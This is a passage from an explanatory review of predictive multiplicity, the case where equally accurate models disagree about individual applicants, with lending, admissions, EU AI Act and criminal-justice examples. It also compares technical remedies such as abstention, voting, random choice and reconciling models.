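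Creel and Hellman interpret such requirements differently. Even if arbitrariness is harmless in itself, the law has good reasons to require an explanation, which can help to expose discrimination, let an applicant correct a false record, or show her how to improve her chances. The laws also give the applicant less than she wants. The lender must explain its refusal, for example by saying that her income was too low, but it need not tell her why it chose 49 over 43. Black and colleagues acknowledge that it has to justify its way of making decisions only if it faces a claim of disparate impact, meaning disproportionate harm to a protected group.

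### What developers owe

The duty to look for less discriminatory models has the clearest basis in existing law. Under the official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a practice with a disparate impact is unlawful if the lender could reasonably meet its business need as well by less disparate means. Black and colleagues infer that a lender takes a legal risk if it doesn't adopt the least discriminatory of its equally accurate models. The duty protects groups, so it helps an individual only if her refusal is part of a disparate impact on her group.

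They also propose that developers have a broader duty to choose a model deliberately. A choice is arbitrary, in their terms, if the developer makes it without thought or without noticing that there was a choice. The developer should write down a "meta-rule", a set of requirements beyond accuracy with a reason for each. In their example, a lender requires that the model be more than 95% accurate, use only information about recent banking activity, and have nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups, so that people who would repay have a similar chance of approval in each group.

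The requirements should specify the results developers want. If they want smaller racial disparities, removing a suspicious input may not help, because a model with other inputs can make the same predictions. Black and colleagues cite research in which two credit models agreed on every case, although one appeared to base its decisions on gender and the other on income and tax payments. Developers should also record how much money, staff and data they had, so that an auditor can judge whether they searched hard enough.

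Several models may pass the meta-rule and still disagree about the applicant. The developer should keep all of them and choose a way to settle the conflicts, such as a majority vote or a random draw. Black and colleagues recommend a majority vote for centralised authorities such as governments, which need to be consistent. For private lenders and employers, they suggest that each firm might draw its own model at random, so that the same people aren't rejected everywhere.

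If the lender follows this advice, it has a reason for its choice, so the applicant's third premise fails. She gets a justification, though perhaps only that the lender drew lots fairly, and she still may not get the loan. However, Black and colleagues warn that a developer could search for a model that looks respectable but keeps the disparities it wants to preserve. A lender could likewise pick its model first and invent the requirements later, so the written record of them is much more convincing if an outsider can verify when the lender wrote it.

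### Does the EU AI Act create such a duty?

In February 2026, Frohnapfel and colleagues argued that disagreement between equally accurate models conflicts with the EU's AI Act. Their argument concerns "high-risk" systems, which include certain products, such as medical devices (Annex I), and systems used in areas such as education, employment and access to essential services (Annex III). The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system, from deployers, which use it.

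| Provision | What it requires of providers | What Frohnapfel and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy | Accuracy means performance in the intended use, which is broader than the share of correct predictions |
| Article 11 and Annex IV(3) | Technical documentation for the authorities, including accuracy for specific persons and overall | Providers must assess performance for individuals |
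| Article 13(3)(b) | Information for deployers, including performance for specific persons when appropriate | Providers could give deployers a tool that measures conflict for every individual |

The first inference has good support. In its request for technical standards, the European Commission says that "accuracy" refers to a system's ability to perform its task and should not be confused with statistical accuracy.

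The second is much less certain. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers must, "when appropriate", describe a system's "performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues replace "or groups of persons" with an ellipsis, and their quotation from Annex IV has an ellipsis in the same place. Under the full wording, a provider could argue that it complies by reporting accuracy separately for, say, men and women or different age groups. Frohnapfel and colleagues write in their summary that the Act requires the assessment to cover specific individuals, but their detailed analysis is more cautious and states that it "can include" them.

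They draw their own link to competing models, arguing that if models with similar overall accuracy strongly disagree about a person, none of them can make a reliable prediction for her, so the conflict ratio is a suitable measure of individual performance. High conflict is a useful warning, but low conflict is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable, because all the models may share a mistake. A deployer who relied on the ratio alone could be too confident in those cases.

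Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act doesn't specify how to select the specific persons, and that a provider may not know whom a deployer will use the system on. They suggest the tool partly to solve this problem. They also advise deployers to involve a human in high-conflict cases, which they say goes beyond what the Act currently requires.

None of these duties applies yet. Frohnapfel and colleagues gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk rules and mentioned a pending proposal to amend the Act. The EU has since adopted the amendments and published them on EUR-Lex, its official legal database, on 24 July 2026. The rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the same date, and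 2 August 2028 for AI systems embedded in products.

The amendments also let small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, provide the Annex IV documentation in a simplified form that the Commission will design. They allow the Commission to limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for AI in certain products if other EU product law gives at least equivalent protection.

Even on the broadest reading, providers would owe this information to authorities and deployers. An applicant could benefit if a lender saw that the models conflicted and reviewed her case, but the three provisions don't give her a right to the model that would have approved her. Technical standards may settle how providers should measure performance, and the postponement gives standards bodies more time to publish them. When Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote, it was unclear whether those standards would deal with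 individuals.

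## A field experiment and a survey on the effect on people

An applicant who objects to the lender's choice of model assumes that another model would have changed her outcome. She is right if the model makes the decision. But if a loan officer decides after seeing the model's score, the officer might have declined her whichever model the lender used.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this at a highly selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They wanted to measure algorithmic sensitivity, their term for how much a decision changes when the decision-maker sees a more favourable prediction instead of a less favourable one for the same person.

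### Two scores for every applicant

The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores during the pandemic, while the number of applications rose. To help admissions officers decide where to focus, researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from academic records and other information in the application. The models used the same inputs and method but were trained on slightly different past years. Their accuracy was similar. Model 2 did slightly better on validation data, but it was trained partly on older applications, so its advantage might not have lasted into the new cycle.

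Officers saw the prediction as a score from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the applicant was in the top tenth. The two models gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants (73.2%), and the average gap across all applicants was 1.49 points. The models disagreed most often about people in the middle of the range. For each application, Lee and colleagues chose at random which model's score the officers would see.

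The experiment needed two models. Applicants with high scores usually have stronger applications, so they would get in more often even if no officer saw a score. To find the effect of the score itself, the researchers had to vary it among otherwise similar applicants. Deliberately lowering some people's scores would have harmed them. With two similarly accurate models, every applicant got a genuine score from a model the university could reasonably have used. The models also had to disagree, because the choice between them made no difference to the 5,240 applicants who got the same score from both.

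### The effect on admissions

Write *H* for the higher of an applicant's two scores and *L* for the lower. Let *Y*(*H*) be 1 if she gets in when officers see the higher score and 0 if she doesn't, and define *Y*(*L*) in the same way for the lower score. Then

algorithmic sensitivity = average of *Y*(*H*) − *Y*(*L*) over all applicants whose two scores differ

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. But the model was chosen at random, so applicants whose higher score was shown were similar to those whose lower score was shown, and the difference between their admission rates estimates the average effect of showing the higher score instead of the lower one. Lee and colleagues calculated this difference separately for applicants whom model 1 rated higher and those whom model 2 rated higher, then combined the two results.

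| Applicants | Admitted with higher score shown | Admitted with lower score shown | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 4.5% | 4.2% | +0.3 (−0.7 to +1.2) |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 4.3% | 3.7% | +0.6 (−0.3 to +1.5) |
| All whose scores differed | 4.4% | 4.0% | +0.4 (−0.2 to +1.1) |

All three intervals include zero, and Lee and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of sensitivity. They note that the experiment could not detect effects smaller than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so at the top of the interval, the luckier draw would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out a large average effect in percentage points, but not a modest advantage.

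If officers relied on the score, the effect should grow with the gap between the two scores. Lee and colleagues report the results by gap size, but for applicants whom model 1 rated higher, the reported differences have the opposite sign from the one the reported admission rates imply. The table below uses the admission rates to correct the signs and combines both groups.

| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Effect of showing the higher score, in points (95% interval) |
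|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.5 (−1.6 to +0.5) |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.2 (0.0 to +2.5) |
| 3 | 2,213 | +2.4 (+1.0 to +3.8) |
| 4 | 1,156 | +0.4 (−1.7 to +2.5) |
| 5 | 462 | −4.3 (−7.2 to −1.4) |
| 6 | 164 | +1.2 (−2.9 to +5.3) |

The effect doesn't grow steadily, which supports their conclusion. The large negative effect at a gap of five comes from only 12 admissions. Officers admitted 11 of the 232 applicants whose lower score they saw and 1 of the 230 whose higher score they saw. It is hard to see why a better score would hurt someone this much, so chance is the most likely explanation. Chance could also explain some of the positive effect at a gap of three.

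Still, the corrected figures make the null result less secure for large disagreements. For applicants with gaps of two to six points, the combined effect is +1.1 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.9. Nobody planned this grouping in advance, so the effect is only weak evidence that officers were sensitive to larger gaps. A new experiment could test that sensitivity directly.

Lee and colleagues also looked at the 3,561 applicants with differing scores who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, since these people had a better chance of admission. With the signs corrected, the effect is about +0.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +2.4. Again there is no clear effect, and the estimate is less precise than the main result.

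### Why automated decisions are different

The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university told them to treat the score as a rough guide to where to focus. The university did not automatically admit or reject anyone based on the score.

If the university had instead admitted everyone with a score of 10, an applicant with a 10 from one model and a 7 from the other would have gotten in only if the university used the first model. Lee and colleagues' result doesn't apply to a system like this, or to a lender that declines everyone below a threshold, because no person reviews the prediction before the decision is made.

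It may not apply to every system with a human decision-maker either. Lee and colleagues suggest that their result could be explained by officers giving the score little weight, or by officers using it but ignoring small differences. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Admission rates rose steadily with the score, but that would happen even if no officer looked at it, because the models were trained to predict admissions. If the officers mostly ignored the score, a university that gave it more weight could see a larger effect.

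The 14,305 applicants also don't correspond exactly to a disputable region. A 5 from one model and a 6 from the other count as a disagreement here, though a university that used the models to make yes-or-no decisions might reject the applicant with either one. Lee and colleagues did not separate applicants who resembled past ones from those whose records were unlike anything in the validation data. They did report results by demographic group, and the effect for applicants from underrepresented minorities was +1.6 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +4.0. But an applicant from a minority doesn't necessarily fall in a gap in the data, so this breakdown can't replace the missing comparison.

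### Risk scores in court

Lee and colleagues compare their result with earlier research on courts, whose findings are mixed. The study closest in design is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. It concerned the hearing at which a judge decides whether to release someone after an arrest. The judge got a printout with three risk scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even.

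In the preliminary data on 1,891 cases, the judge released 74.4% of people without cash bail when the printout was available and 74.8% when it wasn't. Some groups showed hints of an effect, including more lenient decisions for women. This trial tested whether having a score at all matters, while the admissions experiment tested whether it matters which score officers see.

Judges in Virginia responded to risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. A score below a cutoff led to a recommendation to avoid jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, even though the two groups had almost the same scores. An equally accurate risk tool could easily have put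 some of these defendants on the other side of the cutoff, so the choice of tool in Virginia could plausibly change someone's sentence.

The judges still used a lot of discretion. Fewer than half of the people recommended for a sentence without jail or prison received one, and judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. The judges also seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

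A reform in Kentucky helps separate the effect of a score from that of a recommendation. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state began recommending that they not set money bail for people at low or moderate risk, without changing how it calculated the risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that judges' decisions not to set money bail then rose by about 50% for these defendants. This was partly because the reform also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. After accounting for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% rise in such decisions, for cases near the cutoff, to the recommendation alone.

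One explanation is that judges can deflect blame by pointing to the recommendation if someone they release then commits a crime. The officers in the admissions experiment had no such recommendation, so they had less reason to follow the score. But the judge in Dane County got one and made largely the same decisions anyway, so recommendations don't always have a large effect. An organisation that wants to know whether its choice of model affects people would have to run a test with its own staff.

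### Do people think it is unfair?

Even if the choice of model rarely changes an outcome, people may object to how an organisation makes it. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed 358 US adults, whom they recruited online. Each respondent considered one of eight uses of AI:

- **Higher stakes:** finding tumours in scans, offering a preventive care plan, putting employees on probation, and choosing whom to audit for tax.
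- **Lower stakes:** upgrading airline passengers, rebooking them from an overfull flight, giving customers early access to an app, and removing fake reviews.

Respondents rated the system's fairness before and after learning that a second model, which agreed with human experts just as often, sometimes disagreed with the first. Meyer and colleagues expected the ratings to fall, but the overall average hardly changed (*p* = 0.70). On a seven-point scale, agreement that the system would make good or fair decisions fell by 0.12 points, while agreement that using it was appropriate or comfortable rose by 0.13.

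This doesn't show that people are indifferent to the problem. Before the first rating, every respondent had already read that equally good models can make different mistakes and that this is common. Some may have taken this into account in their first rating, which would hide a fall between the two ratings. The survey also had no comparison group that rated the system twice without hearing about the second model.

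### How people want to settle disagreements

Respondents had much clearer views about what to do when the two models disagree. Each person made eight choices between pairs of options, some of which came with a small drawback, such as a $5 higher air fare or a 15-minute longer wait to see a doctor. People would choose an option they neither liked nor disliked in about half of its comparisons.

| When the models disagree | Share of comparisons in which people chose it |
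|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
| Train a more complex model and use its answer | about 60% |
| Give the person the better outcome | about 58% |
| Use the original model's answer | about 42% |
| Give the person the worse outcome | about 33% |
| Choose the outcome at random | 28% |

The survey left out the option of giving everyone the better outcome where this was impossible, as with a limited number of first-class seats.

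Before seeing these options, respondents described in their own words what the organisation should do. Of the 358 respondents, 244 suggested involving a human and only 10 suggested a random choice. So the preference for a human expert wasn't just a result of the list they later saw.

Preferences also depended on the decision. A human expert was about 10 percentage points more popular when the stakes were high, and random choice was about 11 points more popular for benefits than for penalties. Of the ten people who suggested random choice on their own, five were considering seat upgrades. These results fit the argument for lotteries when goods are scarce. Some philosophers defend random choice as the fairest method, but it was unpopular overall.

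People also preferred keeping the original model to choosing at random. Meyer and colleagues point out that the two are much alike for someone who faces the system only once, because she can't predict the result of either. They suggest that people may see a fixed model as more predictable or accountable.

### What stated preferences can show

These answers help predict complaints. If a lender keeps one model without considering others, or tosses a coin, many people will probably want a justification. The survey can't show which option leads to fewer mistakes or treats people more consistently, because respondents compared only descriptions of the options, not their results.

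The descriptions may also have favoured the human expert. In each scenario, the organisation checked its AI by measuring how often it agreed with human experts. This made the experts the standard of correctness, so it was natural to turn to them when the models disagreed. Respondents didn't learn how often two experts would disagree. They might have found a doctor's decision less appealing if they had known, for example, that two doctors often give different answers about the same scan.

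The cases were hypothetical too, and none involved a loan. Respondents did not know whether the models disagreed about them personally. Meyer and colleagues expect people would rate a system as less fair if they knew their own result depended on the choice of model, but didn't test this. Opinions may also differ outside the United States.

Neither the survey nor the admissions experiment isolates people in regions without validation data. Survey respondents knew that the two models disagreed about some cases, but not whether the organisation had ever checked either model on similar people. They might accept a model's answer about someone who resembles thousands of past cases but reject it for someone who resembles none. To find out, researchers could describe both kinds of people to respondents and compare the responses. They could also repeat the admissions experiment and measure the effect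 separately for applicants unlike anyone in the validation set.

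## What happens when the disagreement is resolved

Survey respondents didn't know how many mistakes each remedy would cause, but researchers have worked this out for most remedies, by proof or by testing on data.

### Giving everyone the best available answer

A lender could approve everyone whom at least one equally accurate classifier would approve. *Cross-model Fairness* defines this rule, the most-favourable classifier, as the highest answer that any member of the equal-score set gives, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

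*M*(*x*) = the largest *f*(*x*) among all *f* in *F*(*s*)

When the perfect thresholds lie between 42 and 50 thousand, this rule approves everyone earning more than 42 thousand. The rule doesn't always belong to the same family as the classifiers it combines. If two classifiers have straight boundaries that cross, the area that at least one of them approves has a bent boundary, which no single straight line can reproduce.

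Sokol and colleagues prove two results about the rule. The first is that its recall, the share of deserving people it approves, is never lower than that of any classifier in the set, and its specificity, the share of undeserving people it refuses, is never higher. The rule approves everyone whom at least one classifier approves, so it can differ from a given classifier only by approving people whom that classifier refuses. Each deserving person added this way raises recall, and each undeserving person added lowers specificity.

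The second result applies to families so flexible that every person has at least one classifier in the set that approves her. The rule then approves everyone, so recall is 100% and specificity is 0%.

The earlier example from Marx and colleagues shows both results. It has 100 people in four equal groups, and those with exactly one of two features deserve approval.

| Classifier | Deserving, approved | Deserving, refused | Undeserving, approved | Undeserving, refused | Accuracy |
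|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only people with both features | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 75% |
| Refuses only people with neither feature | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 75% |
| Approves only people with just the first feature | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 75% |
| Approves only people with just the second feature | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 75% |
| Most-favourable classifier | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

All four ordinary classifiers are linear, so even a family of straight lines can be flexible enough to approve everyone.

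If the required score is 100%, validation cannot reveal this drawback. Classifiers that meet the requirement agree on every validation case, so the most-favourable classifier also scores 100%, even if it approves nearly everyone outside the validation set.

### The cost on real data

Sokol and colleagues built the most-favourable classifier for each group of equally accurate models from OpenML. These classifiers were nearly always less accurate than the models they came from, by up to 15%.

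German Credit was an exception. About 70% of the people in that data set belong to the favourable class, so approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time. The extra approvals therefore raised accuracy for groups of models that were below 70% and lowered it for groups above 70%. On Adult, only 24% of people are in that class, so extra approvals are much more likely to be wrong.

The effect on accuracy depends only on the people whose refusals the rule reverses. Suppose it reverses 100 refusals among 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those 100 people would repay. The lender corrects 30 mistakes and makes 70 new ones, so accuracy falls by four percentage points. Accuracy rises only if more than half of the reversed refusals were mistakes, as it did with the lowest-risk policy on the Catalan prison data.

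The most-favourable classifier cost nothing in the most accurate groups for Credit Approval and German Credit, whose models already agreed about every test case.

### Refusing to decide

A lender can instead leave disputed applications undecided and pass them to a person. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analyse a simple version in which the lender picks any classifier that fits all the labelled cases, uses it wherever all such classifiers agree, and abstains everywhere else.

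If the labels contain no noise and the correct classifier belongs to the family, this lender never makes a wrong decision. The correct classifier is then among those that fit all the labels, so when they all agree, their prediction is correct.

No other strategy with the same guarantee can decide more cases. If a lender decides about someone inside the disputable region, at least one classifier that fits the data contradicts that decision, and the data cannot rule out that this classifier is correct.

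Many systems abstain when a single model's predicted probability is close to 50%, but El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that this isn't the optimal rule. One model can be very confident about an applicant while another that fits the data just as well is confident of the opposite.

The drawback is coverage, the share of people about whom the lender makes a decision. For *K* classifiers and *n* labelled cases, with probability at least 1 − *α*, coverage is at least

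1 − ( *K* ln 2 + ln(1/*α*) ) / *n*

With 1,000 cases and *α* at 5%, this guarantees coverage of 93% for 100 classifiers and 30% for 1,000, but gives no guarantee for 10,000. El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that no formula of this kind can do better by more than a constant factor, because with some families and populations the lender has to abstain this often.

For infinite families of classifiers, coverage can be zero. In one example, people lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the correct straight line runs between them. Anyone inside a polygon whose corners are approved cases is approved under every line that fits the data. But an arc touches such a polygon only at the corners, so everyone else on the arc is in dispute, however many cases the lender has.

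A lender using linear classifiers can follow the rule without mapping the disputable region. When someone applies, the lender adds her to the labelled cases, first as "approve" and then as "decline", and checks each time whether a straight boundary can still separate the two classes. If a straight boundary can separate them both times, she is in the region.

With noisy labels, a lender can't realistically aim for zero mistakes. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) shows that a lender can still match the best classifier in the family if it abstains in the right places. Under a condition on the noise, the share of people it leaves undecided shrinks as it gets more data. The exact method is computationally hard, so the paper uses an approximation.

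### Abstaining when trained models disagree

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) tests a more practical method. Several trained models vote, and the system abstains unless the majority is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The last column below shows the accuracy on decided cases alone, calculated from the published accuracies, which count every abstention as a mistake.

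| Data set | Undecided, 10 models | Undecided, 20 models | Accuracy of an ordinary vote, 20 models | Accuracy on decided cases, 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 29.1% | 16.5% | 74.7% | 79.5% |
| Adult | 4.3% | 2.4% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 3.9% | 2.3% | 82.2% | 82.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.9% | 3.6% | 92.0% | 93.6% |

With only five models, the system never made a decision, because even a unanimous vote is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Five models choosing between two labels at random would all agree one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time.

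The figures also imply that an ordinary vote would have been correct for only half of the undecided cases on German Credit and Adult. The lender would lose little by ignoring the vote for these people, though it would have to review about one in six applicants on German Credit.

Cavus ranked people by regret, the variance of their predictions when the labels are redrawn, and abstained on the least stable predictions first. On German Credit, recall rose from 92% to 100% as coverage fell. On several of the other five credit data sets, recall dropped towards zero at low coverage. Cavus takes this as a sign that the trees' positive predictions were arbitrary. The drop also points to a risk in the method. If positive cases are rare, the most stable predictions may nearly all be negative, so the system misses the few positive cases that remain.

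### Collecting labels inside the region

New labels can shrink the disputable region, while abstaining leaves its size unchanged. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's method collects new labels only for cases inside the current region.

The lender can skip the labels outside the disputable region and still end up with the same set of classifiers as if it had collected every label, as long as the correct classifier is in the family. Wiener and colleagues explain that the correct classifier then agrees with all the remaining classifiers outside the region, so a label there would not eliminate any of them.

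For thresholds, the saving is large because the chance that the *t*-th random case falls in the region is only about 2/*t*. Over 1,000 cases, these chances add up to about 14 labels. A lender that can choose which incomes to ask about can narrow the region with even fewer. A label at 46,000 pounds halves the region between 42,000 and 50,000, whether the borrower repays or defaults, and ten labels chosen this way reduce its width from 8,000 pounds to about 8.

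For other families, the method may save no labels. Wiener and colleagues prove that it requests at least as many labels as there are cases in the largest compression set that arises during the run. A compression set is the smallest group of cases whose labels would rule out the same classifiers as all the labels so far. With intervals and only "decline" labels, that group contains every case, so the method requests every label. With a family that can produce any labelling, each new label settles the answer only for people with that exact record.

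Labels can also be hard to get. To learn whether someone earning 46 repays, the lender has to give her a loan and wait. A prison would have to release someone it might otherwise have kept, and then wait five years, the period the Catalan study uses to define reoffending.

### Narrowing the family

A lender can also reduce disagreement by ruling out some classifiers. In the earlier example, the lender considered intervals and had 99 "decline" labels, and the disputable region covered essentially everyone. If the lender requires that a higher income never count against an applicant, only thresholds remain. The thresholds that make no errors on the validation set all lie above its highest income, so only people who earn more than that are in dispute. On average, they make up about 1% of the population.

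This requirement, called monotonicity, adds information that the labels don't contain, and it can be false. Suppose the loan is part of a subsidised scheme for people on middle incomes. The correct classifier then has an upper income limit, so the requirement rules that classifier out. The remaining classifiers can agree about high earners and all be wrong, so abstaining where they disagree no longer prevents mistakes.

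Other restrictions remove the disagreement without adding any information. If the lender always uses the highest perfect threshold, its family has one member and no disputable region. Unless the lender has a separate reason to prefer high thresholds, it has only hidden an arbitrary choice in the definition of the family.

Sokol and colleagues discuss an intermediate case, in which developers break ties in accuracy by comparing precision (the share of approvals that are right) and then recall. They call relying only on such measures a stopgap, because it probably has no basis in the problem itself. They prefer restrictions, such as monotonicity, that subject experts can defend and that also make the model easier to interpret.

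Even well-founded restrictions can leave a lot of disagreement, as they did among the replacement models for RisCanvi, which all met a monotonicity requirement.

### Majority votes

A majority vote gives each person the prediction that most of the models make. *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) tested votes among 10, 20 and 30 neural networks. On credit-risk data, a vote of 30 networks was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for an average single network. On loan-approval and reoffending data, the gain was less than one percentage point.

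Voting also makes decisions more consistent when the lender retrains its models, but *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* reports that some inconsistency remains with ordinary voting. Suppose 52% of the networks that training can produce would approve an applicant. A majority vote of 21 networks approves her about 57% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 about 90% of the time. The larger vote is more predictable, but 48% of the possible networks would refuse her, and a small change in the training method could reverse the majority.

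A vote doesn't settle what a refused applicant should do next. Lenders can give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to her application that would reverse the decision. Jiang and colleagues generated one from each network in the majority and found that it worked, on average, for only 53% to 76% of the networks in that majority. In 34% to 70% of cases, none of these explanations worked for the whole majority.

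Their own method selects networks and explanations that are consistent with one another. It always found an explanation that worked for every network it selected. But the basic version overruled the majority in up to 6% of cases, and on the credit-risk data it was up to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary vote.

### Random choice

If a lender draws one of its models at random for each applicant, two people with identical records have the same chance of approval but may get different answers. If it draws one model for everybody, those two people get the same answer, but a single draw decides every disputed case. Either way, an applicant's chance of approval depends on which models the lender chose to draw from.

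Drawing a model at random is, on average, exactly as accurate as the average model in the pool, so it loses no accuracy compared with picking one of several tied models, but it gives up the gain from combining them. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) compared a separate draw for each person with averaging the predictions of all 25 models in a pool. On four data sets, the draw was 1% to 4% less accurate in relative terms.

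### How two models can correct each other

All the remedies so far leave the models as they are. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use the disagreement between two models to improve them. Their procedure works with predicted probabilities:

1. Find everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than a chosen amount *ε*.
2. Split these people into those to whom the first model gives the higher probability and those to whom the second does.
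3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the share of people who actually repaid.
4. Take the model and group with the largest error, counting larger groups more heavily, and shift that model's predictions for the group to match the observed share.
5. Repeat until the models disagree by more than *ε* about less than a chosen share *α* of people.

Suppose model A gives 100 of 1,000 borrowers a 70% chance of repaying, model B gives them 50%, and 55 of those 100 repay. Model A's prediction is 15 points too high, and model B's is 5 points too low. The lender therefore lowers model A's predictions for this group to 55%, and the gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to 5.

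The procedure must end, because each round makes one of the models more accurate. If the models disagree about a share *α* of people, at least one of the two groups contains *α*/2 of the population. The models' average predictions for that group differ by more than *ε*, so at least one average is *ε*/2 or more away from the truth. Correcting it lowers that model's average squared error by at least

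(*α*/2) × (*ε*/2)² = *αε*²/8

The error cannot fall below zero, so the number of rounds is limited. Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially about many people, at least one of the models can be improved.

The original family of models can still have large disputable regions, because the corrected model may no longer belong to it. Roth and colleagues argue that predictive multiplicity comes from restricting the family. A lender that must use a straight line or a small decision tree may not be able to use the corrected model.

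Agreement also doesn't make the models right. Roth and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so the chance is always 0% or 100%. Records of past weather look the same in both worlds, so two forecasters who both say 50% agree but can't tell from the data which world they are in.

The guarantee doesn't cover small groups, because the lender needs enough outcomes to measure each group's average. Estimating a repayment rate to within about five percentage points takes roughly 400 people. If the group makes up 1% of the lender's customers, the lender needs about 40,000 recorded outcomes. For people whose predictions remain in dispute, Roth and colleagues suggest using a panel of experts or the most favourable prediction, which a lender can better afford when few people are affected.

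Even after the correction in the example, a lender with a 52% cutoff would approve these borrowers using model A and refuse them using model B.

### Reconciling a whole pool of models

Haghighat and colleagues adapted this procedure to pools of 25 models, including logistic regression, several kinds of tree-based model and neural networks. Their version, pairwise reconciliation, starts with the pairs that disagree most. It searches for at least 15 validation cases on which one model's prediction is higher than the other's by a set margin, then corrects whichever model is less accurate on those cases. In the experiments, the correction gave equal weight to the true labels and the pool's average prediction.

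They tested two other methods. Local patching finds the validation cases most similar to a new person and, if a model's errors on those cases mostly point in one direction, shifts its prediction for that person. Outlier correction changes labels that strongly contradict the models' average prediction. This can fix recording errors, but it can also change correct labels for people who really are unusual.

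The table shows changes relative to averaging the 25 original models. Each value is the mean over ten random splits of the data. Disagreement is the share of comparisons in which two models' predictions differ by more than five percentage points.

| Data set | Disagreement, pairwise reconciliation | Accuracy, pairwise reconciliation | Disagreement, local patching | Accuracy, local patching | Accuracy, best single model |
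|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −99.7% | +0.3% | −40.0% | −0.5% | +0.4% |
| COMPAS | −99.8% | −0.7% | −18.9% | −1.8% | +0.4% |
| Folk Mobility | −90.5% | +1.0% | −20.8% | −0.8% | −0.1% |
| Folk Travel | −96.1% | +2.6% | −21.9% | −4.2% | +2.6% |

Pairwise reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy. But picking the model that did best on the validation set was about as accurate or better on three of the four data sets, so the main benefit of reconciliation was agreement.

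Some of that agreement follows from the method itself, because half of each correction moves a model towards the pool's average whether or not the average is right. The average gap between the highest and lowest of the 25 predictions for a person fell by 70% to 90%, less than the disagreement between pairs of models did. This gap matters to an applicant because a single favourable model is enough to put her classification in dispute.

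Combining all three methods gave about the same accuracy as pairwise reconciliation alone and reduced disagreement by 88% to 99%. It also brought predictions closer to the outcomes of similar people in the validation set. Most of this improvement came from local patching, because pairwise reconciliation only corrects predictions where models disagree and so misses the errors they share.

Even after the existing models are reconciled, an applicant could train a new one. If it belongs to the original family and reaches the required score, it is as good a rival as it would have been before. Reconciliation shrinks the disputable region only if the corrected models are accurate enough for the lender to raise the required score.

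### Applicants unlike any past case

The lender with ten validation cases has no outcomes for anyone earning between 42 and 50 thousand. Suppose 300 new applicants have incomes spread evenly across this gap, and those earning at least 46 thousand will repay, though the lender doesn't know this.

Reconciliation cannot help here. Perfect yes-or-no classifiers never disagree about a validation case, so the lender has no group on which to compare them with real outcomes. With predicted probabilities, pairwise reconciliation might apply a correction based on other people, because it corrects the predictions for any new person about whom the same two models disagree in the same direction. The models would then agree about her without any evidence from people like her. With the experiment's setting of five neighbours, local patching would compare an applicant earning 46 with the people earning 31,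 38, 42, 50 and 55. Three of them defaulted and two repaid, a split too even to trigger a correction.

A vote among the models is no more informative. If the fitting program always puts the threshold halfway between the two nearest cases, every model has a threshold of 46, and the vote is unanimous only because of how the program works.

The most-favourable classifier approves all 300. With the earlier figures of 1,000 earned on each repaid loan and 5,000 lost on each default, the lender loses 600,000 overall. The lender could not have predicted this loss from its validation set, because the classifier scores 100% on it. Abstaining avoids the loss from automatic approval, provided the lender's models disagree in the gap. But it creates 300 manual reviews, and the reviewers have no records of similar borrowers either.

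New labels are much cheaper in this example. If the lender first makes seven loans, one at each whole thousand from 43 to 49, three borrowers default and four repay, at a net cost of 11,000. The perfect thresholds then all lie between 45 and 46, and only about 38 of the 300 applicants remain in dispute.

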